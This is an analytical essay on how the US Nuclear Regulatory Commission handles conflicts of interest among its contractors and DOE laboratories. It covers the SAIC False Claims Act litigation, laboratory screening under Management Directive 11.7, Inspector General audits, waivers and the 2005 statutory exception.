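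Meanwhile SAIC was working for companies that wanted to recycle the metal. In 1997 DOE hired British Nuclear Fuels to clean up buildings at its Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, and British Nuclear Fuels hired SAIC to help. SAIC wrote standards, taking account of an existing NRC guide, to assure its client that the project would be safe for the public. At the same time it was advising the NRC on what might replace that guide.

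In 1999 SAIC also worked for Bechtel Jacobs, another DOE contractor at Oak Ridge, estimating the doses from recycled scrap and weighing the costs and benefits of recycling, much as it was doing for the NRC. The government alleged that an employee had pasted material from an NRC report into one for Bechtel Jacobs. Gerald Motl, an SAIC vice president who worked on the 1999 NRC contract, was an officer and board member of the Association of Radioactive Metal Recyclers. This trade group was campaigning for a national standard on the subject SAIC was studying for the NRC.

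The government later complained of two more interests, both weaker. SAIC had sought recycling work with the company Alaron, which never won the contract it needed. SAIC had also spent years developing a plasma furnace for radioactive waste, but the furnace never came into use.

The NRC found out in October 1999, when a member of the public at an open meeting accused SAIC of working for companies with a stake in the outcome. When the NRC asked about other recycling work, SAIC disclosed its work with British Nuclear Fuels and Bechtel Jacobs. The agency ordered SAIC to stop work. Early in 2000 the two sides ended the contract, and SAIC gave up its claim to an unpaid invoice.

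### Did work for DOE contractors count?

SAIC's main defense was that its clients were doing DOE's work. The law exempts DOE's main contractors from NRC licensing for work on DOE sites, so SAIC argued it had reasonably concluded that these clients weren't "regulated by the NRC" and that it had nothing to disclose.

The government answered that the NRC's rule covers help to any organization the agency regulates, even if the job itself falls outside its authority. British Nuclear Fuels and its subsidiary planned to sell metal from Oak Ridge, and the metal would come under NRC rules once it entered general commerce. The subsidiary also held a Tennessee license issued under NRC standards. Several SAIC employees admitted at trial that they had known some of this.

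The other answer was that SAIC had to disclose any role that might bias its judgment, regardless of who regulated its client. The government presented evidence that SAIC hoped for more work from British Nuclear Fuels.

The courts let the jury decide whether SAIC had made an honest mistake. Judge Tatel accepted that some of the evidence supported that claim, but he thought there was also enough to find that SAIC knew it should have disclosed the work. If the courts had fully accepted SAIC's argument, NRC consultants could have avoided disclosing a great deal of work at DOE sites, including work for companies that hoped to sell the material they cleaned up.

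### A $6.5 million verdict and $78

The Justice Department sued SAIC in 2004, mainly under the False Claims Act. Under that law, anyone who knowingly submits a false bill to the government owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. But SAIC had done the work it billed for, and the payment forms didn't ask about conflicts. So the government argued that by asking for payment, SAIC had implied that it was keeping the important promises in its contracts, a theory known as implied certification.

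In July 2008, after a trial of about a month, the jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims and made 17 false statements. It put the government's loss at $1,973,839.61. The court tripled that sum and added $577,500 in penalties, or $7,500 for each of the 77 violations. The jury also found that SAIC had breached the 1992 contract and awarded $78 for the breach. The total came to $6,499,096.83. The trial judge upheld the verdict in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (Roberts, 2009).

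The jury arrived at such different sums because the judge told it to calculate them differently. For the fraud claims, jurors had to decide how much less the NRC would have paid if it had known about the conflicts, ignoring any value it got from SAIC's work. NRC officials testified that they would have paid nothing, so the loss was everything the agency had paid on those claims. For the breach of contract, jurors had to find the sum that would put the NRC where it would have been if SAIC had kept its promises. Their answer of $78 suggests they thought the work was worth almost exactly what the NRC had paid for it.

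### The appeal

SAIC appealed, and in December 2010 it won a new trial on the fraud claims. But the appeals court rejected its main argument, that a bill could be false by implication only if the contract expressly made payment depend on the broken promise. Tatel, writing for the court, gave the example of a company that agrees to sell the government 91-octane gasoline, delivers 87-octane and sends a bill that mentions only the number of gallons. The bill is still false if the octane rating mattered to the deal. The NRC had likewise "contracted to buy conflict-free advice." The government had to prove that this promise was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay, and that SAIC knew it was material.

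The appeals court sided with SAIC on how to determine what a company knows. It rejected the trial judge's instruction that jurors could add together everything SAIC's employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. In a large firm, one employee may know about the NRC contract and another about the work for British Nuclear Fuels, though the two have never spoken. The court thought that combining such pieces of innocent knowledge would punish companies for carelessness under a law meant for fraud. A company could still be liable if it had deliberately or recklessly kept itself from learning the truth.

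The court also rejected the way the jury had measured the loss, which assumed that conflicted advice was worthless. The government could try to prove that it was, but SAIC had to be allowed to show that the NRC had received something useful. The court upheld the judgment for breach of contract and the $78 in damages.

### What one person had to know

Back in the trial court, both sides asked for a ruling without another trial. Roberts (2013), in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, refused both requests. He held that, to show actual knowledge, the government had to identify one SAIC employee who knew both that the company was breaking its promise and that the promise mattered to the NRC's decision to pay.

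Of the 13 employees the government named, Roberts found enough evidence against only one, the scientist Michael McKenzie-Carter, and only for 1999. Others knew about the overlapping jobs, but the government hadn't shown that they also knew about the promises in the NRC contracts and why those promises mattered.

The government could also try to show that SAIC had been reckless. Two witnesses described faults in the company's system for checking new work for conflicts. It left out some business relationships, described some projects incompletely and lacked the right key words for others, so a search could miss a conflict. Another employee had not seen documents that might have changed his answer when he assured the NRC that there were no conflicts. Roberts thought a jury could conclude from this evidence that SAIC had been reckless.

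Keeping a company's teams apart is meant as a safeguard, but under the appeals court's knowledge rule it also makes fraud harder to prove. At Shoreham, for example, the utility had offered the assurance that the firm's two divisions knew nothing of each other's work. Another federal appeals court had raised this concern in a case against a DOE contractor at Savannah River, warning that companies might set up offices that signed certificates and knew nothing else. The exception for recklessness partly addresses the problem, but the government then has to prove that the firm was reckless in how it kept its records.

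In 2014 SAIC, by then called Leidos, agreed to pay $1.5 million, and there was no second trial. The fraud claims ended as allegations, with no finding of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Science Applications International Corporation Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million*. The settlement was less than a quarter of the 2008 judgment and about three quarters of the first jury's estimate of the NRC's losses, before that amount was tripled.

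### The Supreme Court's later test

In 2016 the Supreme Court addressed implied certification in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar*. A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid for treatment by staff who lacked the required qualifications, and a teenage patient had died. The Court accepted that a bill can be false by implication, at least if it makes specific statements about the service and omits a breach that makes those statements misleading. Like Tatel, the Court held that the breached requirement doesn't have to be labeled a condition of payment.

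But the Court called its test for materiality "demanding." A breach isn't material just because the government could have refused to pay if it had known. Courts should also look at what the agency does when it learns of such breaches. If it pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the breach wasn't material.

A case like SAIC's would probably be harder for the government to win now. SAIC could argue that a bill for completed tasks makes no specific statement about independence, and the Supreme Court left open whether simply asking for payment is enough. NRC officials' testimony that they would have refused to pay would still count, but SAIC would ask whether they had ever refused anyone. The government could reply that the NRC stopped the work within months of learning about the conflicts, but it could not make that argument for an agency that usually ignored undisclosed conflicts.

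### What the penalties achieved

SAIC's $1.5 million settlement was less than the $1.97 million it received from the NRC contracts, but most of that revenue presumably went on doing the work. If SAIC would have lost the contracts by telling the truth, and its profit on them was 10 percent, then staying silent gained it about $200,000. The expected loss from the settlement exceeds that gain if the chance of getting caught is better than about 13 percent. A decade of legal fees lowers that threshold further.

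Nobody knows how likely contractors are to get caught, though. Brenner learned about Science Applications because someone attached certain papers to a memo, perhaps by mistake. The NRC learned about SAIC because one person who came to a meeting knew something about the recycling business. These two chance discoveries don't show how many conflicts went unnoticed, and if most did, even triple damages may not deter much.

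Penalties also do little about conflicts that a company hasn't noticed. They do give it a reason to improve its system for checking new work, which is useful because SAIC's evidently had gaps. But no fine would have helped at Shoreham, where the firm couldn't always tell when it was working for the NRC. The remedy there was better records of who was paying for each laboratory subcontract.

The lawsuit also came too late to save the recycling rule, which the NRC gave up on in 2005, nine years before the settlement. The conflict may not have been why the agency gave up, since people had opposed such rules long before anyone knew about SAIC's clients. But NRC employees testified that the conflict had made their work harder. Ending the contract took a few months and probably protected the agency more than the lawsuit did.

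### The price of biased advice

When Roberts considered the loss in 2013, he had evidence for nearly any figure between zero and the full price. One witness called the quality of SAIC's work "extremely high," and the NRC's project manager had testified that its openness and fairly cautious results made it "the opposite of a conflict." The NRC kept using the work after it learned about the conflicts, but it also paid for an independent review. Cheryl Trottier, an NRC official who had overseen SAIC, said the agency could no longer base its rule on the work as planned because the public didn't trust the work. She suggested that the only way to remove every trace of bias would have been to redo all the work.

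Both views could be right. A dose estimate can be correct and still be nearly useless for defending a rule to people who have just learned that the contractor who made the estimate works for the scrap business. The NRC hired SAIC partly to avoid repeating every calculation itself.

The cost of having someone else check the work may be a more practical measure of the loss. An agency's contracts could require the contractor to pay for an independent review if an undisclosed conflict came to light. The sum would usually be much smaller than triple damages, but the agency could collect it without proving what any one employee knew.

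## How the NRC screens work it places with national laboratories

The firm in both of those cases was a private company. NRC officials had once hoped to avoid such conflicts by sending work to the national laboratories, which by the late 1970s received most of the agency's outside spending. In April 1979, Congress's auditor, GAO, wrote in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's System for Acquiring and Using Outside Assistance and Expertise* that using the laboratories would not guarantee freedom from conflicts or the other benefits officials expected. GAO wanted the NRC to justify each laboratory project in writing, compare costs when someone else could do the work, and have its contracts division review the justification. A month earlier, GAO had found the NRC's controls over laboratory projects too weak to ensure that the agency got the best work at a reasonable price.

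In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that it agreed about the paperwork and would document its choices. But it interpreted GAO's report as accepting its reasons for using the laboratories and objecting only to how the agency had applied and recorded them. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with what GAO wrote in April about conflicts of interest. The NRC also promised to consider having the contracts division review every justification, "along with a number of other alternatives."

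The reply also warned against "pass through contracting," in which an agency orders work from a laboratory just so that the laboratory can hand it to a commercial firm without competition. Three years later, the Shoreham hearing showed that the NRC had difficulty even finding out which firms its laboratories had hired.

### Why the contractor regulation does not apply

The NRC hires engineering firms by contract, but it obtains work from national laboratories by placing orders with DOE under section 205 of the 1974 Act. Most of the ordinary purchasing rules don't apply to those orders. The NRC (2017) explains why in Management Directive 11.7, its internal procedure for placing and monitoring work at DOE laboratories. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not cover work that federal employees largely do themselves, or dealings between agencies in which "contracting is incidental to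 the purpose of the transaction." The NRC's regulation for private contractors supplements the FAR, so it doesn't cover these orders either.

Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act covers national laboratories because it applies to anyone who proposes to make a "contract, agreement, or other arrangement" with the NRC for the kinds of work it lists. The NRC therefore has to check for conflicts of interest before it orders research from a laboratory, just as it does before it hires a firm. For laboratories, it follows an agreement with DOE and an internal directive instead of a published regulation.

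The NRC also has weaker remedies against a laboratory that breaks the conflict rules than against a private contractor. The government could sue SAIC for breaking its contract with the NRC, but the NRC's agreement for a laboratory project is with DOE, and federal agencies don't ordinarily sue each other. Under the directive, the NRC can stop the work or end the agreement, and the project's manager must report any violation to the NRC's Inspector General.

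### The memorandum with DOE

The NRC and DOE signed their first memorandum of understanding on laboratory work in 1978, the year Congress passed section 170A. The memorandum set the policy for research that the NRC pays for at DOE's sites. The NRC later added a standard procedure for placing the work, called Bulletin 1102, and a joint committee to coordinate with DOE.

In 1982, the year of the Shoreham hearing, GAO recommended that DOE negotiate conflict-of-interest provisions into its current contracts with all its operators. It also recommended that the operators follow the intent of the federal guidelines on hiring consultants and report regularly on how much of this hiring they did. GAO later recorded that DOE had carried out both recommendations. The second would have helped the NRC staff who spent July 1982 trying to trace Science Applications' subcontracts.

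The agencies revised the memorandum in 1998. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, signed it on October 15 and the Secretary of Energy, Bill Richardson, on November 24, according to a later agreement in the NRC's files. The revised text lets the NRC order and pay for laboratory services and amends the provision on organizational conflicts of interest, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010). The NRC needed DOE's agreement, and its catalog describes the version sent out for signature as incorporating DOE's revisions, so DOE helped shape the rules for screening its own laboratories.

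In a February 1999 staff paper, the NRC (1999) described conflicts of interest at the laboratories as "isolated situations" that it had resolved under its existing procedures. When it found an acceptable alternative to a laboratory with a conflict, it generally moved the work. For example, it had planned to have a DOE laboratory help review spent fuel applications, but decided that the laboratory had a significant conflict and gave the job to the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, a research center that the NRC sponsors.

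The same paper mentions a pilot program, begun in November 1997, to test outside regulation of DOE sites. If the NRC had become the sites' regulator, it would have been taking advice from laboratories it also regulated, and the exceptions would have become routine.

The 1998 memorandum apparently still applies, since the NRC's 2017 directive names it as the source of the conflict-of-interest requirements between the two agencies. The agencies signed a separate agreement on advanced reactors in 2019 and updated it in 2025 (Rorie, 2025, *DOE, NRC update MOU on responsibilities for new nuclear projects*).

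### What the laboratory has to disclose

Management Directive 11.7 gives NRC staff instructions for applying the memorandum. The current version, dated July 24, 2017, replaced one approved in January 2012 (NRC, 2012). The NRC's *Volume 11*, a catalog of its procurement directives, lists it as active. The directive could be rewritten, because in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale within 18 months. But 11.7 was not among the draft directives that the NRC Office of the Inspector General reviewed between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

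In the earlier example, the laboratory team that helped a developer build its fuel model is now the obvious choice to check that model for the NRC.

An NRC project manager, usually someone who knows the technical subject, first has to justify using a laboratory at all. The manager researches the market and then has to support at least one of six reasons:

- The laboratory has unique skills or a unique combination of them.
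- The work needs special facilities or equipment.
- It depends on patents, trade secrets or other protected information.
- The laboratory has knowledge from earlier work that anyone else would need a lot of time to acquire.
- The work is urgent, and not because the NRC failed to plan for it.
- The country needs to keep the laboratory's capability alive in case of a national emergency.

Except when citing the last reason, the manager must also state that the work won't put DOE in direct competition with private companies, because DOE doesn't accept work that does.

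These are sensible reasons for choosing a laboratory, but several are also signs of a possible conflict of interest. The manager could truthfully cite the fuel team's unique skills and knowledge from earlier work, but the team gained both by working for the developer. The ban on competing with private firms adds to the concern because it steers laboratory projects toward subjects on which the NRC has few other experts to consult. Avoiding a conflict of interest is not among the six reasons, although the NRC had included it in its 1979 criteria.

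The NRC then sends the laboratory a request for a proposal, which contains a conflict-of-interest clause. The laboratory has to review its past, current and planned work and disclose anything similar to the NRC's project or in the same technical area. For each job, the proposal should give the scope, the dates, the financial impact and the name of someone who knows about the work. The clause also binds any contractors and subcontractors, including individual consultants. If such a clause had applied to the laboratories in 1982, Science Applications could not so easily have worked for the NRC without knowing that it was doing so.

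The clause is stricter about past work than the commercial regulation. A laboratory has to disclose all related past work, usually for the previous five years, so the fuel team's work for the developer would have to be disclosed even if the two had no further dealings. The requirement covers work for DOE, such as a government reactor program, as well as work for private customers.

A five-year disclosure period is short for reactor development. A team reviewing a model it built seven years ago might not have to disclose that work.

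### Who looks for the conflict

When companies compete for a contract, a losing bidder has an incentive to point out any of the winner's clients that could create a conflict of interest. Laboratories don't compete for NRC orders, so the NRC has no losing bidders to alert it. This problem is recognized in the directive, which makes NRC and DOE staff, and their contractors, responsible for finding conflicts.

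It also says that the project manager and the contracting officer should study the laboratory's proposal and ask its lead scientist, DOE's contracting officer and NRC colleagues working on the same design about possible conflicts. They should also check the laboratory's website, its published papers and what people say at professional meetings. This improves on the commercial regulation because it directs officials to seek out the kind of information that exposed SAIC only by chance.

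The manager must then decide whether the laboratory has conflicting roles that might bias its judgment in its work for the NRC. The directive gives four examples of situations that might cause such bias.

| Laboratory | What the NRC wants | The laboratory's other role |
|---|---|---|
| A | A review of part of a computer code that models accidents | It developed the code |
| B | Help with maintenance inspections at ten nuclear plants | It is developing a maintenance program for utilities at the request of their research institute |
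| C | A review of an advanced reactor's instruments and controls | It has asked the NRC to approve the same design |
| D | An analysis of sodium fires for a review of an advanced reactor | The site is doing work on design changes that would make such fires less likely in commercial reactors |

Laboratory D has no outside customer, because DOE, the laboratory or its contractor is paying for the design work, and it may not have worked on the reactor under review. But if it found that sodium fires were a serious danger, that finding would cast doubt on a type of reactor it is trying to make acceptable. The NRC accepts that a government development program can bias a laboratory's judgment as much as a commercial contract can.

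Under the directive, a laboratory's other work can create a conflict only if it concerns a similar subject. DOE's general mission of promoting nuclear power isn't enough. If it were, every DOE laboratory would have a conflict in every reactor review, and the screening would no longer separate the risky projects from the rest. The limit is practical, but it means the screening doesn't cover the pressure that comes from DOE's ownership of the laboratories.

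If the manager finds no conflict, the file must contain a thorough analysis of what the laboratory disclosed and an explanation of why it doesn't amount to a conflict. If the manager finds a possible conflict, the manager tells the contracting officer, who calls a meeting that includes the NRC's lawyers. The people at the meeting decide whether the conflict is real and what to do about it. DOE can argue its case, but the NRC makes the final decision.

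The screening is weakest at the project manager's first answer. The manager wants the work done, may have a deadline, and has already argued in writing that this laboratory is the right one. The contracting officer shares responsibility for screening but probably can't judge whether two pieces of reactor analysis overlap. Under the directive, the lawyers get involved once someone has noticed a possible conflict, so they may never see a file in which the manager wrongly answered no.

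### Moving the work

To try to remove a conflict, the NRC can ask the laboratory to give up the other work or transfer it to another site. It can also move its own project, or the part that causes the conflict, to a different DOE laboratory. If the conflict is serious, the NRC can stop the work until the conflict is resolved.

None of these would help much with the fuel team. The team has already finished its work for the developer, so the laboratory has no work left to give up. The NRC would have to send the review to a different laboratory, if one had people who understood the fuel. That would prevent self-review, though DOE owns that laboratory too. Under the commercial regulation, the NRC treats companies with the same owner as one contractor. It doesn't treat DOE's laboratories this way, and if it did, moving a review from one to another wouldn't remove the conflict.

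The difference has some justification. Different organizations run most of the laboratories and compete for DOE funding, so a scientist at one laboratory may be willing to criticize another's model. The laboratories are more independent of each other than two divisions of a company whose managers share the profits, but they are not independent of DOE's plans.

If the NRC can't remove the conflict and finds nobody else who can do vital work, its top staff official can approve a waiver.

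### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General's staff examined how this process worked in 2009, under an earlier version of the directive. On July 13 of that year, the NRC had 186 active agreements with DOE laboratories, worth about $365 million. The research office had 119 of them, worth $151 million. The office that reviewed new reactors had only 11, worth $147 million. Most agreements ran for one to five years, but Pacific Northwest Laboratory had been working under one since 1997, reviewing the environmental effects of extending reactor licenses.

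The auditors checked 37 randomly selected files to see whether the laboratory's proposal addressed conflicts of interest and whether the NRC had resolved any that came up. In 35 of the files, someone had addressed the question. Six of those 35 showed a potential conflict, and the paperwork showed that the project manager had obtained waivers for three and resolved the other three.

The auditors couldn't tell from the other two files, because one contained the NRC's standard question about conflicts but no answer from the laboratory, and the other lacked the laboratory's proposal. Even so, the NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the NRC complied with section 170A and was consistent in assessing and resolving potential conflicts. That seems a little generous. If the sample was typical, about ten of the 186 agreements had the same gap, though with so few files the true number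 could easily be much lower or higher.

The six potential conflicts show that project managers sometimes found a problem and acted on it, which counts in the NRC's favor. They also suggest that conflicts at the laboratories were no longer the isolated cases the staff had described ten years earlier. If the same rate held across the 186 agreements, about 30 would have involved a potential conflict and about 15 would have had waivers.

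The 29 files that addressed conflicts and showed none are harder to interpret. Some of those laboratories, perhaps nearly all, had no conflict. But others may have left something out of their proposals, and the auditors' method could not have revealed it. They read the NRC's files, interviewed its staff, and spoke to DOE's auditors about financial audits. They do not report comparing any laboratory's answer with a list of its other projects. An auditor who opened SAIC's file in 1998, for instance, would have found that SAIC had answered the question about conflicts.

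No one checked whether the laboratories' advice was biased. That would have required other experts to repeat some of the laboratories' analyses, or at least to look for assumptions that consistently favored the industry. The auditors had set out to test the NRC's internal controls, and reading files was a reasonable way to do that. A contractor had already reviewed 80 files for the NRC in 2008, using a checklist from the directive. These reviews show how well the NRC followed its procedure, but a laboratory could pass every step of that procedure and still give biased advice.

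The sample also provides little evidence about the agreements where bias might matter most. The 11 new-reactor agreements made up 40 percent of the money, but the auditors chose one file in five regardless of value, so they could expect to draw only about two of them.

### Reasons for choosing a laboratory

The auditors were much more critical of how the NRC justified using laboratories. They read 38 justifications from 37 files, one of which contained two. In 20, the NRC hadn't shown why a laboratory was a better choice than a commercial firm, and 32 contained no evidence that anyone had considered commercial firms.

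Some of the claims were plainly wrong. One project manager chose a laboratory to examine a piece of a radioactive reactor vessel head because it had a shielded workshop and could analyze metals, but private companies could do the same. Another wrote that only one laboratory could survey new instruments and controls, though many organizations could have done so. Others argued that the work involved companies' trade secrets, but the auditors pointed out that companies routinely share such information under confidentiality agreements.

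To test the claims of uniqueness, the auditors described 18 kinds of laboratory work to executives at a private research organization. The executives were confident that they could do 12 of them, including technical support for certifying new reactor designs. The auditors acknowledged that this didn't prove the organization could do the work. They also asked only about ability, and the organization might have had conflicts of interest for some of the work. For instance, it had carried out safety inspections of critical welds in reactor vessels, and had modeled how soil and structures move together, both for the NRC and for a private spent fuel storage site.

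The auditors worried that the NRC might be overpaying because it hadn't looked for competitors. The same failing also weakens its conflict screening. Before the NRC grants a waiver, it is supposed to establish that nobody else can do the work, which is hard to know if it seldom looks at other sources. It is unclear from the audit whether the three files with waivers were among those in which the NRC hadn't considered commercial firms. If they were, the NRC may have accepted conflicts that it could have avoided with little effort by contacting other firms.

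The auditors gave three causes. The directive was vague about how to consider commercial firms, the files usually lacked the reasoning behind the choice, and nobody outside the office that wanted the work had to review projects worth less than $1 million. That threshold exempted 146 of the 186 agreements from outside review. An official inside the office reviewed each justification but evidently accepted many weak ones.

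### What changed afterward

The NRC's managers agreed with the Inspector General's seven recommendations, and the 2017 directive reflects several of them. It requires project managers to research the market and record the results. They may not use a laboratory's earlier work to justify giving it more unless they have confirmed that no suitable commercial source exists. A contracting officer must now approve every justification, whatever the project is worth. GAO had asked for something very similar in 1979.

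The auditors also recommended a new memorandum under which DOE would send the NRC the results of its laboratory audits, but this recommendation seems to have had less effect. DOE's auditors had questioned about $11 million of laboratory costs in eight reports covering 2004 to 2007, and some of that might have been the NRC's money. The NRC wasn't receiving the reports because the 1998 memorandum didn't provide for it, and in 2017 the directive still relied on that memorandum. Financial audits wouldn't normally look for conflicts of interest, but they do examine who is paying for what inside a laboratory, and the NRC otherwise gets this information mostly from the laboratory's own proposal.

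Determining whether the new rules work better would take another audit. In March 2026 the NRC Office of the Inspector General had seven audits of the NRC in progress, but none concerned the agreements with DOE laboratories. Their subjects included restarting closed reactors, cybersecurity inspections and staff bonuses.

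## What the NRC does when every qualified expert has a conflict

Most of the NRC's conflict rules assume that it can hire someone else. If the only people who understand a new fuel helped its developer, turning them away leaves the NRC to review the fuel without expert help. The agency can accept the conflict and try to control it, or pay for experts who don't work for the industry, and it has tried both.

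### The ordinary waiver

A waiver is a documented decision to use a contractor despite a conflict of interest. Under the NRC's *Organizational Conflicts of Interest*, its regulation for private contractors, a waiver has to meet three conditions:

- The work is vital to the NRC's program.
- Nobody can do it satisfactorily except a contractor whose interests raise a question of conflict.
- The NRC can neutralize the conflict through the terms of the contract, or by reviewing and watching the technical work.

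The contracting officer decides whether to ask for a waiver, and the NRC's lawyers and the director of the office that wants the work have to agree. The senior procurement executive then has to recommend it. The executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official, makes the final decision and can grant the waiver only after finding that it is in the best interest of the United States. The NRC has to put the justification and the approval in its Public Document Room.

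In one of the regulation's worked examples, ABC Corp. offers to help the NRC revise its guidance on protecting workers from breathing in radioactive material. ABC Corp. has written and run protection programs of this kind for utilities and expects to continue. Because it is the only bidder that can do the work and the NRC considers the guidance vital, a waiver may be justified if the NRC records in the file how it will guard against bias.

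The firm would help write guidance for its own customers and would know which requirements cost them the most. But people who had never run such a program might write guidance that no plant could follow.

The third condition is the hardest to judge. Technical review protects the NRC only if the reviewer knows enough to notice a biased assumption, and an agency with plenty of such people would need the contractor less. Still, checking work is often easier than doing it, so an engineer who couldn't build a model of a new fuel might be able to test whether the model predicts the results of known experiments.

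The NRC can also grant a waiver if a conflict turns up after work has begun and ending the contract would not be in the government's best interest. The second condition is probably easier to meet at that point, because a replacement would have to start again.

### The search for substitutes

In January 1998, the NRC's staff faced the possibility of needing many more waivers because the agency had just begun its pilot program on regulating DOE sites and the laboratories were taking on more commercial work. In a paper that month, SECY-98-003, the staff set out the options and promised to search for other experts. William Travers, the executive director, reported the results to the commissioners in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (1999), also known as SECY-99-043.

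Teams made up of a contracts specialist, a lawyer and a technical expert reviewed the laboratory projects of ten NRC offices for work that would create a conflict if the NRC regulated DOE. Five offices had none, and the other five had such work in 28 technical areas. The NRC advertised these areas three times in August and September 1998 in the government's bulletin of contract opportunities and also emailed university nuclear departments.

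The NRC received 215 statements of ability from 72 firms and universities. By December the teams had judged each one for technical competence and possible conflicts, and had found substitutes for the laboratories in 24 of the 28 areas. But in 23 of those 24 areas, at least some of the firms or universities had potential conflicts, and in seven areas all the capable ones did.

Travers emphasized the 24 areas and concluded that commercial sources should be available for most of the NRC's needs. But only 17 areas, about 60 percent of the total, had at least one capable source with no apparent conflict, and that is the more useful number if the aim is advice free of conflicts.

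The choice could be very narrow even in those areas, as a sample of the results shows.

| Technical area | Companies assessed | Technically able | Able, with no apparent conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Methods for risk assessment | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Computer codes for severe accidents | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Strength of the reactor vessel's lower head | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8 | 1 | 0 |
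| Fuel behavior | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fire protection | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The four areas without a substitute were digital instruments and controls, fire protection, radiation damage and fuel behavior. Two companies applied to study digital controls, but neither showed any research experience. The fire protection companies had mostly done design work and non-research studies. None of the five applicants in radiation damage had facilities for testing irradiated material. The NRC also found nobody outside the laboratories who could test highly irradiated materials for cracking, although it found firms for the rest of the work on cracking.

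Fuel behavior differed in that one company had the skills, but the staff ruled it out because it was doing similar work for licensees. The staff was less strict in mechanical engineering, where the only capable company also had past and current industry clients but still counted as a substitute. If the staff had treated the two areas alike, the total would have been 25 or 23.

The search was also limited to those who answered the notice, and the staff relied on their descriptions of themselves. Five firms offered to evaluate radiation safety but none showed that it could carry out inspections, which the staff found "puzzling" because the two jobs require the same expertise. A second, clearer notice would probably have found some inspectors. But some firms on the list might not have been able to do much work. Many of those offering help with radiation safety or waste disposal had fewer than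 100 people, and a single NRC project could have occupied all of a firm's employees.

Some of the conflicts were hypothetical, because the staff assumed that the NRC would license DOE's work in all 28 areas. A long history at DOE sites therefore counted against a firm, and every applicant had a potential conflict in criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions. The NRC never took over broad regulation of DOE's sites. In March 2000 it told Congress that it could resolve most of the issues from the pilot program under its existing rules, but it objected to a bill that would have made it regulate all of DOE's activities at once.

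For reactor licensing, the NRC's reactor office identified 12 commercial sources that could help in at least some subjects, but the best of them worked extensively for licensees or also worked for DOE. If a conflict ruled out a laboratory, the office would "most likely" be unable to find a commercial replacement without a conflict.

### Five votes for waivers

Travers proposed to keep the existing rules and rely on waivers, which he thought the NRC might need much more often than before. If the same conflict kept arising in one subject, the executive director could approve a class waiver for the whole subject. That would have stretched the NRC's regulation, which provides for waivers "in specific cases." The agency would also no longer have to look for an alternative each time, so it might miss a new firm that had entered the field since the last search.

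As another fallback, Travers suggested that the NRC could sign task-order contracts with several firms in advance, then give each job to a firm without a conflict. This would avoid a new competition for every job, but the NRC would have to watch for contradictory advice if it split one review among several firms. For the study of engineered barriers for nuclear waste, the staff also suggested hiring the experts as NRC employees. The last resort was to ask Congress to change the law.

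All five commissioners approved the plan, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). Chairman Shirley Jackson also wanted the staff to be ready to expand the agency's own research center in case DOE took ownership of spent fuel at reactor sites.

Greta Dicus worried that frequent waivers might damage the credibility of the NRC's policy and make it look as though DOE faced a lower standard. She approved the plan on condition that the staff monitor waivers for DOE conflicts. If the number rose noticeably, the staff should tell the commissioners and propose a change in the law. Nils Diaz and Jeffrey Merrifield agreed, and Merrifield thought changing the law might prove more prudent.

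This was an odd remedy for the problem Dicus described. If many waivers would make it look as though DOE got easier treatment, a law allowing easier treatment would make that official, and the same laboratories would still do the work with the same conflicts. A change in the law would at least be open, and Congress would have to vote on it. But it might also deprive the NRC of a useful warning, because a rising number of waivers is a sign that the agency is running out of independent experts. Neither Travers's paper nor the commissioners' comments included a baseline for measuring a rise.

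### The 2005 exception

In August 2005, Congress amended section 170A as part of the Energy Policy Act. The amendment lets the NRC make an agreement with DOE or the operator of a DOE facility "notwithstanding any conflict of interest." To use this authority, the NRC must determine that it cannot mitigate the conflict and that "adequate justification exists to proceed."

A month earlier, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Fees Reauthorization Act of 2005* (2005) had explained the same provision as it appeared in another bill. The committee meant it for "extraordinary circumstances" in which the NRC needed expertise found only in DOE's laboratories. The two-sentence explanation doesn't mention any rise in waivers. Diaz, by then the NRC's chairman, and McGaffigan testified at the hearing that covered the bill.

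The exception differs from the ordinary waiver on almost every point.

| | Ordinary waiver for a contractor | 2005 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who can benefit | Any contractor | DOE or the operator of a DOE facility |
| Importance of the work | Vital to the NRC's program | No stated condition |
| Other experts | Nobody else can do the work satisfactorily | No stated condition, though the Senate committee intended one |
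| Control of the conflict | The NRC must be able to neutralize it | The NRC must find that it cannot mitigate it |
| Reason to go ahead | Best interest of the United States | Adequate justification |
| Approval | Executive director, after legal and procurement review | The NRC, with no official named |
| Publication | Papers go in the Public Document Room | No stated requirement |

The older route is still open to laboratories, and the NRC has to use it if conditions in the agreement would reduce the effect of a conflict. The exception covers only conflicts that such conditions would not reduce. This explains the reversal on controlling the conflict, which can seem perverse because the worst conflicts qualify for the looser rule. Laboratories still have to disclose their conflicts.

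If the laboratory team were reviewing its own fuel model, the ordinary conditions would require the NRC to neutralize the conflict, perhaps by having its own engineers repeat the most important calculations with a different model. If it had no engineers who could do this, it could not grant the waiver. Under the exception, it could hire the team anyway. The exception therefore matters most when nobody is well placed to catch the team's mistakes.

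Advice from an expert with a conflict may still be better than none. But because the developer has to make the case for its own design, the NRC can instead ask for more tests or require the reactor to run with a larger safety margin. Either would delay the developer or cost it money, which might be unfair if the fuel was in fact safe, though the burden would fall on the company that wants the license. The NRC also wouldn't have to rely on advice it couldn't check. If it makes a finding of adequate justification for using the expert, it ought to explain why neither option would work.

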